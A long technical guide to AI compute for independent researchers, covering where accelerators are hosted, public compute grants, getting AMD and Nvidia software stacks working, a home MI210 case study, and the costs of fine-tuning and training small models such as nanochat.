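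ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the group's finding that only 33 countries host AI hardware in public clouds, and that nine of these have none suited to training. Deloitte quotes the total as 34. Brazil is the only host in South America, and South Africa is the only one in Africa.

The Oxford group found 132 hubs, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the EU. The United States has a fifth of the hubs but nearly three quarters of the computing power, because each hub counts once whatever its size. The count also leaves out clusters that companies keep for themselves. But it covers the hardware that outsiders can rent, so it is the more useful count for a private customer who must keep data within a particular country.

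A data centre's location does not determine who controls it. In *人工智能计算主权*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish between where the hardware is, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of the company that supplied the chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examines 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operate 48% of them by investment value, so American law may also apply to those projects. Investment value is only a rough proxy for computing power.

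Published estimates of China's share of AI compute range from 5% to 15%, and much of the gap comes from differences in method. The 5% covers chips that Chinese companies bought officially or that Huawei made, but not smuggled Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Adding these raises the share to between 7% and 13%, which is consistent with the 10% in the customs count. The 15% is Epoch AI's figure for May 2025, and it covers only large clusters that researchers had identified. The 5%, 10% and 15% figures all exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

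### From public to private ownership

Governments and universities used to own most of the largest AI machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) lists about 500 systems and classifies each owner as private, public or mixed. Companies owned less than 40% of the listed computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

A company's project counts as mixed if a government paid more than a quarter of its cost. The list covers less than half of the world's capacity, and companies disclose less than public owners do, so the real shift may be larger. The shift happened because companies built much faster over this period, not because public machines shrank. Universities can also rent from companies, which the ownership figures do not show.

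### One card beside the largest data centres

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest by computing power. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

At equal efficiency, one H100 would need more than two years to do what Colossus 2 does in a minute. One MI210 would need about 24 years. Colossus 2's computers draw up to 946 MW, while a PC with one H100 draws about 500 W. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks an Amazon site that Anthropic uses slightly higher, at 1,037 MW.

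The gap is also widening quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Between then and late 2026, an H100's computing power relative to the largest site's fell by more than 90%.

### What academic researchers have

University researchers' access to compute is closer to that of private users than to that of the companies. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions about their hardware. Only about a tenth could use H100s, and two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, and their answers are two years old. H100s have probably become more common in universities since then, but the models that academics want to study have also grown.

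The experiments in the same paper are more encouraging. Pythia-1B is an open model with a billion parameters, and its makers trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found settings that would reproduce the training on four GPUs in 18 days. This would take 1,728 GPU-hours instead of 4,608, and would cost about $2,750 at the A100 rate of $1.59 an hour used earlier. Improving the settings costs less than paying for the extra GPU-hours with a larger grant.

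The paper's title refers to the choice academics face between money and time. A researcher with free access to four older cards can often get the same result as one with a large budget, but has to wait months and has time for only a few mistakes.

### Where to apply

Many public programmes require an institutional affiliation, so applicants should check their eligibility before writing an application. The terms in this table are from 2025, and funders often change limits or close programmes between rounds.

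| Programme | Who can lead a project | Usual award | Time to decision | Open without an institution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | Researchers and teachers at US universities and non-profits, and small firms with federal grants | About three months for a start-up project, a year for a full one | Weeks for a start-up project | No |
| UK AI Research Resource, Gateway route | Researchers at eligible UK organisations, and some small firms | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months | Weeks | No |
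| EU AI Factories, Playground | Firms new to supercomputers, especially start-ups | Up to 5,000 GPU-hours over three months | About two working days | Only through a company |
| EU AI Factories, Fast Lane | Firms that already know such machines | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours over three months | About four working days | Only through a company |
| Google TPU Research Cloud | Anyone with a research project to share | Free TPU time, at first for about a month | Days to weeks | Yes |
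| Long-Term Future Fund | People working to reduce catastrophic risks, including from AI | Cash, according to the proposal | One to two months | Yes |

The American pilot began in January 2024 and combines government machines with computing time donated by companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. A graduate student who finds it too competitive can try ACCESS, an older American programme for shared university computers. Applying for its smallest grants requires little more than a short project description and a supervisor's letter.

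Academics in Europe apply through separate calls for science, some of which offer small amounts of computing time for testing and development. Applicants who want an MI250X can apply to LUMI in Finland or Frontier in the United States, which has a separate route for small exploratory projects.

Company credits come with more conditions than public grants. Google has offered cloud credits of about $1,000 per doctoral student and $5,000 per faculty member. Nvidia's academic grants go to professors. AMD's free developer hours are open to people without a university post, but they are enough only for a test, not a project.

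An independent researcher can join a project for which a university collaborator leads the application, which is usually the quickest way onto a public machine. In Europe, a registered one-person company may qualify for the AI Factories if it has a plausible business purpose. People who work on AI safety can join a fellowship such as MATS, which pays for participants' computing, or apply to a charitable fund for cash. The Center for AI Safety has run a free cluster for safety researchers, most of them in academic groups.

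### Writing the application

1. Time a small part of the job on a rented card. Reviewers trust a request for 4,000 GPU-hours far more if it comes from a measured speed, and it makes sense to add about half again for failed runs.
2. Choose a machine that can run the software. Isambard-AI, the larger British machine, uses Nvidia's GH200, whose main processor cannot run programs compiled for an ordinary PC. Dawn in Cambridge has Intel accelerators, which use neither CUDA nor ROCm.
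3. Check the unit. LUMI charges one GPU-hour for an hour on a whole MI250X, although programs see it as two accelerators. Some other programmes award node-hours, and one hour on a four-GPU node is four GPU-hours.
4. Ask for the smallest award that would produce a result. A short report on what a small award achieved is the best support for a larger request.
5. Start as soon as the award begins. Unused time normally expires, and queues get longer when many projects end together. Shared machines also stop jobs after a fixed time, often a day, so the program has to save checkpoints.

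The most common mistake is probably treating the award like a rented machine. Supercomputer users submit jobs and wait in a queue, usually cannot install system software, and may have no internet connection on the computing nodes. Most of these programmes are therefore well suited to processing a batch of 100,000 questions but poorly suited to running a chatbot that has to answer at any moment.

### What an award is worth

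An award of 10,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI would run between four and five chips continuously for three months. Each of its GH200 chips contains an H100, so H100 rental prices give a fair idea of the award's value. The award is worth $27,400 at the October price for completed rentals and $39,200 at the median price advertised in November.

At 40% of peak speed, the award provides about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. That would cover nearly 3,000 of the earlier fine-tuning runs, each training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, but only 2% of the original training of Llama 3.1 8B. Colossus 2 could deliver the award's 10,000 hours in about half a minute.

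Credits are often worth less than their face value because the recipient has to spend them with one company. At Google's list price of $11.06 per GPU-hour for H100s, a $5,000 credit buys 452 hours. The same sum in cash buys 1,730 hours at RunPod's price of $2.89. A researcher choosing between credits and a smaller cash grant can compare them by the number of hours each buys.

### Does public allocation correct the concentration?

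Supporters of public allocation argue that a market gives compute to those who can earn the most from it. Independent tests of a company's safety claims and research on how models work inside earn little money, so a market will underfund both. A committee can give computing time to such projects on their merits. A public machine also lets researchers criticise a company without depending on it for hardware.

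Critics reply that the amounts are far too small to change who holds compute. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GH200 chips, or about 0.03% of the world total at the end of 2025. In January 2025 the British government promised to expand its research resource twentyfold by 2030, but twenty machines the size of Isambard-AI would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's current capacity. Some public programmes also give out time on company hardware, which leaves ownership unchanged and may bring the companies new customers.

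The critics are right about ownership, since no allocation programme so far has been large enough to offset what the five largest companies add in a year. But research does not need a proportional share of the world's chips to be useful. The Pythia reproduction needs 1,728 GPU-hours, about a third of the EU's smallest award, and many studies of existing models need less. A few thousand GPU-hours can make a project possible for someone who would otherwise use a gaming card.

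The objection that these programmes favour institutions is harder to answer. A public funder wants someone accountable for the money and for misuse of the machine. A university already has the staff and contracts for this, but an independent researcher doesn't, however good the proposal. Funders could let an established researcher vouch for an outsider on small awards, since a mistake on a 1,000-hour grant would waste only about $3,000 of computing time. Until they do, people outside institutions will mostly have to rely on cash grants, a willing collaborator or their own money.

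## Getting the software to work on AMD and Nvidia hardware

An accelerator needs several layers of software to run a model, and a fault in any of them can stop the job or slow it to a tenth of the possible speed. Renters pay for the time they spend finding the fault, and grant holders use up part of their grant.

### From the driver to the model

| Layer | What it does | Nvidia | AMD | Typical fault |
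|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Lets the operating system control the card | Nvidia driver | amdgpu | The system does not see the card |
| Platform | Compiles and starts programs for the card | CUDA | ROCm | Its version does not match the driver |
| Framework | Turns a model's layers into operations | PyTorch for CUDA | PyTorch for ROCm | PyTorch ignores the card and uses the main processor |
| Kernels | Carry out the operations on the chip | cuBLAS, FlashAttention | hipBLASLt, AITER | A slow general kernel replaces a fast one |
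| Serving program | Loads the model and answers requests | vLLM, llama.cpp | vLLM, llama.cpp | It is too old for the model's design |
| Model file | Holds the weights | Same file | Same file | A bad conversion produces nonsense |

A kernel here is a small program that runs on the accelerator and does one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Faults in the driver or platform usually stop the job with an error message, but kernel faults are harder to notice. If nobody has written a fast kernel for the chip, the program often uses a slower, general one that still gives correct answers.

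The software versions also have to match. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.1.0 release notes* (2026) list PyTorch 2.14.0 as the newest supported version, but vLLM needs 2.13.0, so updating PyTorch can break a working vLLM installation. The driver is a separate package. According to AMD's *Compatibility matrix*, it works with ROCm versions released no more than a year before or after it. People who rent often cannot change the driver on the provider's machine, so they need a ROCm version that works with it.

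Users usually avoid these problems by running the software in a container, a package that holds a program and all the libraries it needs, but not the driver. AMD, Nvidia and the vLLM project publish ready-made containers. The software versions in a container are fixed, so an old container may not run a new model.

llama.cpp avoids part of the problem because it doesn't use PyTorch. It has its own kernels for CUDA and ROCm, and can also use Vulkan, a graphics interface that needs neither. vLLM is usually the better choice for many simultaneous users, since it manages their caches more efficiently.

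The same model file works on AMD and Nvidia hardware if the serving program supports the model and the chip can handle its number format. PyTorch uses the name "cuda" for AMD accelerators too, so most research code runs on them unchanged unless it includes kernels written for Nvidia. One member of the forum where Zarathustra[H] described an MI210 wrongly claimed that almost all open models need changes before they run on ROCm.

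### Why a fast kernel for one chip is missing on another

AMD gives each chip design a code, which tells the compiler what instructions to produce. The MI210, MI250 and MI250X are gfx90a, and the MI300A and MI300X are gfx942. A kernel compiled only for one of these codes does not run on the other. Nvidia has similar codes, but its programs can include an intermediate form that the driver translates for later chips, so old programs usually run on new Nvidia hardware.

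Recompiling a fast kernel for another chip is often not enough, because the kernel relies on instructions that the other chip lacks. AMD's MI300 series supports arithmetic on 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). The MI200 series supports 8-bit arithmetic only for integers (INT8), so it has to emulate FP8 with several other operations, which can take more time than the smaller format saves.

AMD also has little commercial reason to write new kernels for a design from 2021. Several recent ones leave it out:

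- AITER, AMD's own library of tuned kernels for language models, does not run on gfx90a.
- FlashInfer, an open-source library of attention kernels, runs on the MI300 and MI350 series in its version for ROCm 10.1, according to AMD's *Posts tagged GenAI*, a page of summaries from its developer blog.
- A faster way of grouping matrix multiplications in llama.cpp works only on the MI300 generation. AMD measured a gain of up to 29% with it on Llama 3.1 8B.

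Nvidia owners have the same problem to a lesser degree. FlashAttention-3, a fast attention kernel from 2024, gets its speed from features that the H100 has and the A100 lacks.

### How long AMD will support the MI200 series

AMD still supports these cards, but not for everything. The table shows what the ROCm 10.1.0 release notes (October 2026) list for each generation.

| Software | MI200 series (gfx90a) | MI300 series (gfx942) |
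|---|---|---|
| Driver and PyTorch 2.14.0 | Listed | Listed |
| JAX and ONNX Runtime | Listed | Listed |
| vLLM 0.29.0 | Not listed | Listed |
| SGLang 0.5.18 | Not listed | Listed |
| TensorFlow 2.21 | Not listed | Listed |

The vLLM list includes Radeon gaming cards and laptop chips but not the MI210, so a laptop can have better official support for vLLM than an accelerator with 64 GB of HBM. An owner can still compile vLLM for the MI210, but AMD has not validated the combination.

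AMD's *ROCm 10.2.0 compatibility matrix* (2026) again lists both series, as well as the MI100 from 2020, without end dates. AMD's *System requirements (Linux)* (2026) uses "deprecated" for hardware that keeps its existing features but gets no new ones, and that a later release will stop supporting. In July 2026 the MI210 was fully supported and the MI50 was unsupported. Some programs may still run on an unsupported card, but AMD warns that its prebuilt libraries will cause errors.

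AMD promises no set length of support for the MI200 series, and the best guide is how long it supported the MI50, a card released in 2018. TechPowerUp's *AMD "Vega" Architecture Gets No More ROCm Updates After Release 5.6* (2023) reported that AMD would stop maintaining the card from the third quarter of 2023. In the later ROCm 6.0 notes, reproduced by Linux Compatible, AMD promised bug fixes until the second quarter of 2024, about five and a half years after the card's release. The same period of support for the MI210 would end around September 2027.

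There are some reasons to expect longer support. The MI100 has already had about six years. According to AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 7.10.0 release notes*, AMD also added the MI200 series to the new line of ROCm that began as a preview, which would be strange if it planned to drop these cards soon. The small website techdatorom reports that Anush Elangovan, AMD's vice president for AI software, was aiming for up to ten years of support per GPU, but the source is weak and the figure is an aim rather than a commitment. For comparison, Nvidia's CUDA supported the V100 for about eight years, until version 13 in 2025.

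Someone who buys an MI210 now can reasonably count on about a year of new ROCm releases. After that, the card will still work and a saved container will keep running the models it already runs, but new model designs tend to need new software. A container is worth saving well before support ends, because AMD releases a new version about every six weeks, according to its *ROCm 10.0*, and any update can break a working system.

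### An MI210 in August 2026

Zarathustra[H] wanted a private chat model for a household. At first the card overheated while the server was booting, so it needed the home-made duct described earlier. Getting the software to work then took much longer than making the duct.

The model was Google's Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3.8 billion active parameters and weights stored as 8-bit integers. Zarathustra[H] built a container with ROCm and vLLM, tried several versions of the model until one loaded properly, and got about 44 tokens a second for a single user. The same model had run at about 24 tokens a second on the server's main processor, which has an eighth of the accelerator's memory bandwidth.

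The container lacked AITER, so Zarathustra[H] tried to add it. A ready-made ROCm container for vLLM was too old for Gemma 4. A nightly build, the newest untested version, included a version of AITER that accepted FP8 models but not this INT8 one. Switching to an FP8 model would have required emulation. Another forum member pointed out that AITER does not support gfx90a. The guides Zarathustra[H] had followed were written for newer hardware but did not specify this.

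Zarathustra[H] had also accidentally set vLLM to store the KV cache in FP8, so the card was emulating that format for every token. Zarathustra[H] planned to change this, but the thread has no measurement with a different setting. Zarathustra[H] gave up on vLLM and installed llama.cpp instead.

llama.cpp would not compile on Debian 13 or Ubuntu 26.04 because of conflicts between libraries. It worked on the older Ubuntu 24.04. AMD's list from the month before would probably have saved some time here, since it included Ubuntu 24.04 but not 26.04, and supported Debian 13 only on the MI300X and newer accelerators. With llama.cpp, the card generated 83 tokens a second.

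| Set-up | Tokens per second, one user | Bandwidth ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor, 207 GB/s | 24 | 54 | 44% |
| MI210 with vLLM | 44 | 421 | 10% |
| MI210 with llama.cpp | 83 | 421 | 20% |

The ceiling for the card is 1,600 GB/s divided by 3.8 GB of active weights, ignoring the cache.

### What the gap shows

The same card ran almost twice as fast with different software, so nearly half of vLLM's time per token was avoidable. Returning the card as faulty because of the first result would have been a mistake.

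It is less clear which part of the software was responsible. llama.cpp does not use AITER either, yet it reached 83 tokens a second on an MI210. The emulated cache may have been just as important. Another member suggested that vLLM was reading all 26 billion parameters for every token, which would limit the card to about 62 tokens a second. The vLLM result is consistent with this, but llama.cpp exceeded that limit, so it at least was reading only some of the experts.

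Even the better result, from llama.cpp on an MI210, is only about 20% of the ceiling. Each token took 12.1 milliseconds, while reading the active weights should take 2.4. Chen's measurements suggest that much of the remaining time is spent starting many small operations. In one of his tests, an H100 reached only 27% of its ceiling with a model that does about twice as much work per token, so the MI210's 20% does not suggest a defect.

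The vLLM benchmark also fits this explanation. Each user received a token about every 33 milliseconds when there were ten requests at once, compared with every 23 milliseconds when there was only one. A step that produced ten tokens took less than 50% longer than a step that produced one, so most of the step must have been overhead that did not depend on the number of users.

These results don't prove that llama.cpp is generally faster than vLLM, because the two runs used different model files and cache formats, and the llama.cpp figure comes from a single 86-token answer. Nobody in the thread measured llama.cpp with ten users, where vLLM should do best. For a household of a few people, single-user speed matters more, and Zarathustra[H] was satisfied with it.

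### Faulty model files

The first 8-bit files that Zarathustra[H] downloaded for llama.cpp were unusable. Volunteers had made them from Google's original model and put them on Hugging Face. The model garbled the tags that separate its reasoning from its answer and often repeated itself endlessly, in one case with the phrase "loop-de-loop".

The problem probably arose because the volunteers had converted the model before their tools could handle its new arrangement of experts. Zarathustra[H] solved it by downloading Google's 16-bit version and converting that with a current version of llama.cpp. The fix and the installation took a Friday evening and most of a Saturday.

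The converted model could no longer read images, because llama.cpp keeps the image-processing part in a separate file and Zarathustra[H] had not made one. By then the 16-bit original was gone, so the whole download, about 52 GB, had to start again. The image part did not fit the 8-bit format, so it stayed at 16 bits and takes up a little over 1 GB.

Even a careful buyer could easily have blamed the card for any of these problems. Buyers can't tell much about the hardware from a new model's bad output until they have run an older, well-tested model on the same machine.

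### The MI300X against the H100

The MI300X has much better software support than the MI210 because AMD writes most of its new kernels for the MI300X and its successors. It also has better specifications than the H100, but how much a user benefits from them depends on the program.

In a December 2025 comparison, AMD ran llama.cpp on eight of its accelerators and on eight Nvidia H100s. AMD claims its accelerators had up to 76% higher throughput on a 4-bit DeepSeek-V3 with a 4,096-token prompt, and up to 213% higher on a 4-bit Llama 3.1 70B.

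Both figures are too large for the hardware alone to explain. The MI300X has about 1.3 times the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed and 1.6 times its bandwidth, but 213% more throughput is 3.1 times as much. AMD measured 4,011 tokens a second on the long prompt with Llama. If the 213% refers to this test, the eight H100s processed about 1,280 tokens a second. A single H100 could in theory process about 7,000, so the Nvidia machine ran very inefficiently. The comparison is useful to someone who has already decided on llama.cpp, but an owner of eight H100s would normally use vLLM or a similar program.

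The AMD machine was not running efficiently either. Its eight MI300Xs generated 36.5 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 70B, while Cruver got about 26 from two MI60s with a model of that size. With one user and the layers split between cards, seven of the eight MI300Xs are idle at any moment, so a private user running this model would do better to rent a single MI300X.

Software also changes quickly enough to make old comparisons unreliable. The generation speed AMD reported for DeepSeek-V3 rose from about 37 tokens a second in its earlier llama.cpp guide to 42.5 on the same type of machine, partly because the new version made about a tenth as many calls to a slow memory-copying function. StorageReview reports AMD's claim that ROCm 10 makes inference 3.3 times faster on average than ROCm 7 on equivalent hardware. This is also AMD's own figure, and it would be unwise to expect that much on an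 MI300X running llama.cpp.

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons, is the closest thing to an independent check. Companies submit their own results, but under common rules and with peer review. The September 2026 inference round included AMD's results on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and on DeepSeek-R1, which is the same size as DeepSeek-V3. AMD publishes containers and instructions for reproducing its results. They are better evidence than the llama.cpp test that AMD's software can run large models well. But AMD used its newer MI350 series, so the results don't show whether an MI300X beats an H100.

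For someone renting a single card, the price difference may matter more than any benchmark. At the earlier rates of $1.11 an hour for an MI300X and $2.89 for an H100, the MI300X costs less per token if it runs at 39% or more of the H100's speed. Testing the actual model for an hour on each card would cost $4 and show whether it does. The main risk is an unusual program that depends on an Nvidia-only kernel, because replacing the kernel could take a few days of work, which can easily cost more than the rental saving.

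### George Hotz and AMD

People outside AMD have influenced which of its products work well. The best-known example is George Hotz, a programmer who became famous for unlocking the first iPhone. His company, Tiny Corp, develops the neural-network framework tinygrad and sells computers for running AI models.

In 2024 Tiny Corp stopped work on a computer with AMD graphics cards, Phoronix reported in *Tiny Corp Puts Their AMD-Powered Compute Boxes "On Hold"*. The company complained that the driver was unstable and that "when it crashes or hangs we have no way of debugging it". It wanted to inspect and rebuild the firmware, the low-level program that runs on the card, but AMD kept the source code closed. Tiny Corp began to consider Intel cards and, reluctantly, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which it knew had good software. The dispute was about the 7900 XTX, a gaming card, so it is weak evidence about the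 reliability of an MI300X.

Hotz later asked AMD for two MI300X machines. AMD offered remote access to test machines, but he wanted the hardware itself. In March 2025 he announced on his blog, geohot, that the two machines were in the mail and that AMD had passed his "cultural test". By then his company had replaced nearly all of AMD's software, except the LLVM compiler, with its own, and it planned to adapt this software to the MI300X. Hotz predicted that with good software the MI300X should outperform the H100. He had just invested a quarter of a million in AMD, which gave him a financial interest in the prediction.

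The episode shows that AMD responds to public pressure, at least from a developer with a large audience and something to offer in return. An independent software stack could help everyone who owns the hardware. But ordinary owners cannot expect the same treatment, and the two free machines do not fix their drivers.

AMD has also asked for complaints more widely. A report quoted in a forum discussion started by superkuh says a poll on ROCm drew more than 1,000 responses, many about older hardware. A year later, Elangovan said AMD had addressed all of them, and that older hardware was now supported by AMD "or by the community". At least one reader was doubtful about that last phrase.

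The MI210 case gives some reason for that doubt. A forum member sent Zarathustra[H] a link to one volunteer's adaptation of AITER for the MI200 series, but warned that he had no suitable card to test it on. Volunteers can keep an old accelerator useful for years after its maker stops supporting it, as they have with the MI50, but the owner then depends on a few people staying interested.

### Checking a new machine

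It makes sense to test a new or rented machine from the lowest layer up, because each test relies on the layers already tested.

1. **Is the card seen?** The command `nvidia-smi` on Nvidia, or `amd-smi` on AMD, should list every card with its full memory and a sensible temperature. If a card is missing, the first things to check are the power cable, the motherboard settings and the driver. ROCm also needs a main processor that supports PCIe atomics, which rules out some very old second-hand hosts. Once the card appears there, PyTorch should report it as well.

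2. **Does a matrix test run?** Multiplying two 16-bit matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers takes 1.1 trillion FLOP. At peak speed this takes 6 milliseconds on an MI210, 1.1 on an H100 module and 0.8 on an MI300X. Two or three times as long is no cause for alarm, but a hundred times as long suggests that the main processor did the work. The first run is often slow because the software is still preparing kernels, so only later runs count. It is also worth comparing part of the result with the same calculation on the main processor. On a machine with several AMD cards, a program that hangs may need the boot option `iommu=pt`, which AMD recommends for this problem.

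3. **Is the speed near the estimate?** A small, well-known dense model in an ordinary format is best for this test. The owner should time the prompt and the answer separately. If one user gets less than a quarter of the decode ceiling, the next step is to try another serving program before changing anything on the card. The program's log often shows which kernels it has chosen and whether it is emulating a number format.

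4. **Are the outputs sane?** A model can run at full speed and still write nonsense. A few fixed questions, with random sampling turned off, should give nearly the same answers as the original 16-bit model does on a rented machine or a paid service. The test should include one long prompt and one long answer, because loops and cache errors may not appear in a short chat. If the model reads images or calls other programs, those features need their own tests. When a small model works and the large one does not, the model file is the first suspect, and it is safer to keep the 16-bit original until the converted version has passed every test.

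## Fine-tuning and training on a private budget

A machine that passes these tests can train models as well as run them. Fine-tuning a small model often costs only a few dollars in rent, and training one from scratch to match OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 now costs about $40. But $17,000 buys less than a ten-thousandth of the computing that went into one of today's leading models.

### Fine-tuning step by step

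Fine-tuning is worth trying only after a good prompt has failed, because changing a prompt costs nothing. Fine-tuning teaches a style more reliably than it teaches facts, and the user can usually put facts in the prompt instead.

1. Write the test before training anything. It needs a few hundred questions that the training data doesn't contain, plus some on general skills such as arithmetic. The starting model's score is the figure to beat.
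2. Choose the starting model. Developers often publish a base version, which only continues text, and an instruct version, which answers questions. With a few thousand examples the instruct version is the better choice, since it can already hold a conversation. A small model also allows more attempts for the same money.
3. Choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA is the sensible default. Full fine-tuning makes sense mainly for a large dataset that differs a lot from what the model already knows, such as text in a new language.
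4. Prepare the data. Every example should use the model's own chat template, the set of markers that separate questions from answers. It pays to remove duplicates, read at least fifty examples by eye and keep 5 to 10% out of the training as held-out data.
5. Make a short trial run. A model that trains repeatedly on fifty examples should soon be able to reproduce them, and if it can't, the data or the settings contain a mistake. A hundred steps of the real job then show how fast it runs and how much memory it uses.
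6. Run the job and save checkpoints. To resume the full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model, the program needs about 112 GB of saved data, while a LoRA checkpoint takes a few gigabytes at most. The trial run is the time to check that a checkpoint loads again.
7. Compare the result with the starting model, using the same prompts and the same sampling settings for both.

### An example on an MI300X

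*Practical AI with AMD Instinct MI300X*, a guide Hartford wrote around mid-2025, explains how to prepare this accelerator for fine-tuning. Hartford makes the open-weight Dolphin models. Hot Aisle, the rental company whose machines he uses, sponsors his work. He trains with Axolotl, a free program that runs the training loop, so the user mainly has to supply data and settings.

Axolotl's installer is designed for Nvidia hardware and overwrites other packages, so Hartford runs it first, then swaps in the ROCm version of PyTorch and compiles FlashAttention from source. The worst part was bitsandbytes, a library that many people use to train with quantised weights. One AMD version installed without errors but failed in use, so he compiled an older one. His commands are for ROCm 6.4, so they are now more useful as a checklist than as something to copy.

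The MI300X has enough memory to avoid bitsandbytes. At 16 bits, a 70-billion-parameter model and its LoRA parameters take about 143 GB, which leaves 49 GB for activations.

The table estimates the cost of three jobs on one MI300X running at 30% of its theoretical peak. The smaller dataset has 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and training makes three passes over it. Hot Aisle charged $1.99 an hour when Hartford wrote his guide, and the lowest rate on GPUTable is $1.11.

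| Job | Training tokens | FLOP | Time | At $1.11 an hour | At $1.99 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 8 billion parameters | 7.5 million | 3.6 × 10^17 | 15 minutes | $0.28 | $0.51 |
| LoRA, 70 billion parameters | 7.5 million | 2.1 × 10^18 | 1.5 hours | $1.65 | $2.96 |
| Full fine-tuning, 8 billion parameters | 100 million | 4.8 × 10^18 | 3.4 hours | $3.77 | $6.77 |

Four hours of installation, trial runs and testing would add $4.44 to $7.96, more than any of these runs costs. The main demand is on the owner's time, especially for work on the data. Because each run costs so little, it is reasonable to plan for several full attempts.

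### How a fine-tune fails

Running out of memory is the easiest failure to recognise, because the program stops with an error. It can happen hours into a job, when an unusually long example comes up, so the trial run should include the longest examples. The usual remedy is to process fewer examples at once and add up their gradients over several passes before each parameter update. This gives nearly the same result but takes somewhat longer. If memory still runs out, the owner can shorten the examples or switch to LoRA.

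The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If it climbs sharply or turns into "NaN", which marks an invalid number, training is diverging. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, is probably too high. The owner can go back to the last good checkpoint and try a rate two to ten times lower. A very high loss at the first step has a different cause. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so random guessing gives a loss of about 11.8. If a run starts near that number, the model has probably not loaded correctly.

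A model that overfits memorises its training examples instead of learning the general pattern. The loss on those examples keeps falling while the loss on held-out data rises. An earlier checkpoint is then usually better than the final one, and the next attempt should use fewer passes or more varied data.

Forgetting of earlier skills is harder to notice, because the training and validation losses can both look excellent. A model fine-tuned on legal letters may write them perfectly but become worse at arithmetic or stop refusing dangerous requests. These problems show up only on the general questions in the test. Mixing some ordinary conversations into the training data and lowering the learning rate both help. LoRA usually changes a model less than full fine-tuning does, which limits both the damage and how much the model can learn.

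### Training a small chat model from scratch

The best-documented way to train a complete chat model privately is nanochat, a program by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy. It covers every stage from raw text to a chat page in a browser. The user sets the number of layers, and the program works out the other settings.

Karpathy released the nanochat training code in October 2025. Willison (2025) reported in *nanochat* that four hours on a node of eight H100s at $24 an hour, or about $100, produced a model that could hold a simple conversation. Twelve hours, or $288, produced one slightly better than GPT-2.

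The project now measures how quickly a node can match GPT-2 on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests. OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model had about 1.6 billion parameters and scored 0.2565. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), estimates that training it in 2019 cost about $43,000, for a week on 32 of Google's TPU chips.

nanochat's *Leaderboard* documents the first five records in the table. Karpathy announced the 1.65-hour record on Hacker News, and programmerraja, in *Nanochat*, gives its score.

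| Date in 2026 | Training time on eight H100s | Cost at $24 an hour | CORE score | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 hours | $73 | 0.2585 | First record, with 24 layers |
| 2 February | 2.91 hours | $70 | 0.2578 | 8-bit arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 hours | $66 | 0.2602 | Twice as many tokens per step |
| 3 March | 2.02 hours | $48 | 0.2571 | Different training text |
| 9 March | 1.80 hours | $43 | 0.2690 | Changes found by an AI agent |
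| Later | 1.65 hours | $40 | 0.2626 | More changes found by an agent |

Using the October 2026 rental prices that EconoTimes reports, the fastest run would cost $36 at the price of completed rentals and $47 at the median advertised price. The run times exclude evaluation and the later chat training, so the whole job takes longer. A single H100 gives almost the same result, but takes about eight times as long and costs about the same.

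The January run made 16,704 steps of 524,288 tokens, or 8.8 billion tokens. At 12 tokens per parameter, the model had about 730 million parameters by nanochat's count, which leaves out the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers). The run took 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP and averaged 50% of the node's theoretical peak speed, which is very good for code that anyone can download.

The largest single gain came from switching to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset, which cut training time by 27%. A contributor found it after Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. Somebody with a small budget may therefore gain more from looking for better text than from tuning code.

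The model is still very weak. Karpathy compares talking to it with talking to a kindergartener, and it makes up facts freely. But it is small enough for someone to follow the whole process. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* has students train a four-layer version because course GPU budgets are limited.

nanochat's records also show how easily chance can pass for progress. Karpathy ran the 3 March version seven times with identical settings, and the scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Three of the seven were below GPT-2's score. The average beat GPT-2 by only 0.0006, far less than the variation between runs, so it's more accurate to say that this version matched GPT-2 than that it beat it. A private researcher who trains once and finds a gain of this size should repeat the run before believing it.

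Training a 26-layer model with 32 text sequences per GPU ran out of memory even on 80 GB H100s. Processing 16 sequences at a time, with two passes before each weight update, solved this. Owners of smaller cards can go down to a single sequence per pass.

People who are willing to wait can train some language models without a data-centre accelerator. Bl4ckd09, in *nanochat-d24-base-champion*, used one RTX 4070, a gaming card with 12 GB of memory, to train a 910-million-parameter model with an adapted version of nanochat. Training took about 465 hours, or more than 19 days, in three stretches. If the PC drew 300 W, the electricity cost about $28 at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour.

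### The NanoGPT speed-run

An older competition uses a smaller model and much shorter runs. In *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), entrants use eight H100s to train a model as quickly as possible to a loss of 3.28 or less on a fixed sample of web text. At that loss, the model's predictions are on average about as uncertain as a choice between 27 equally likely tokens. The reference model has 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2.

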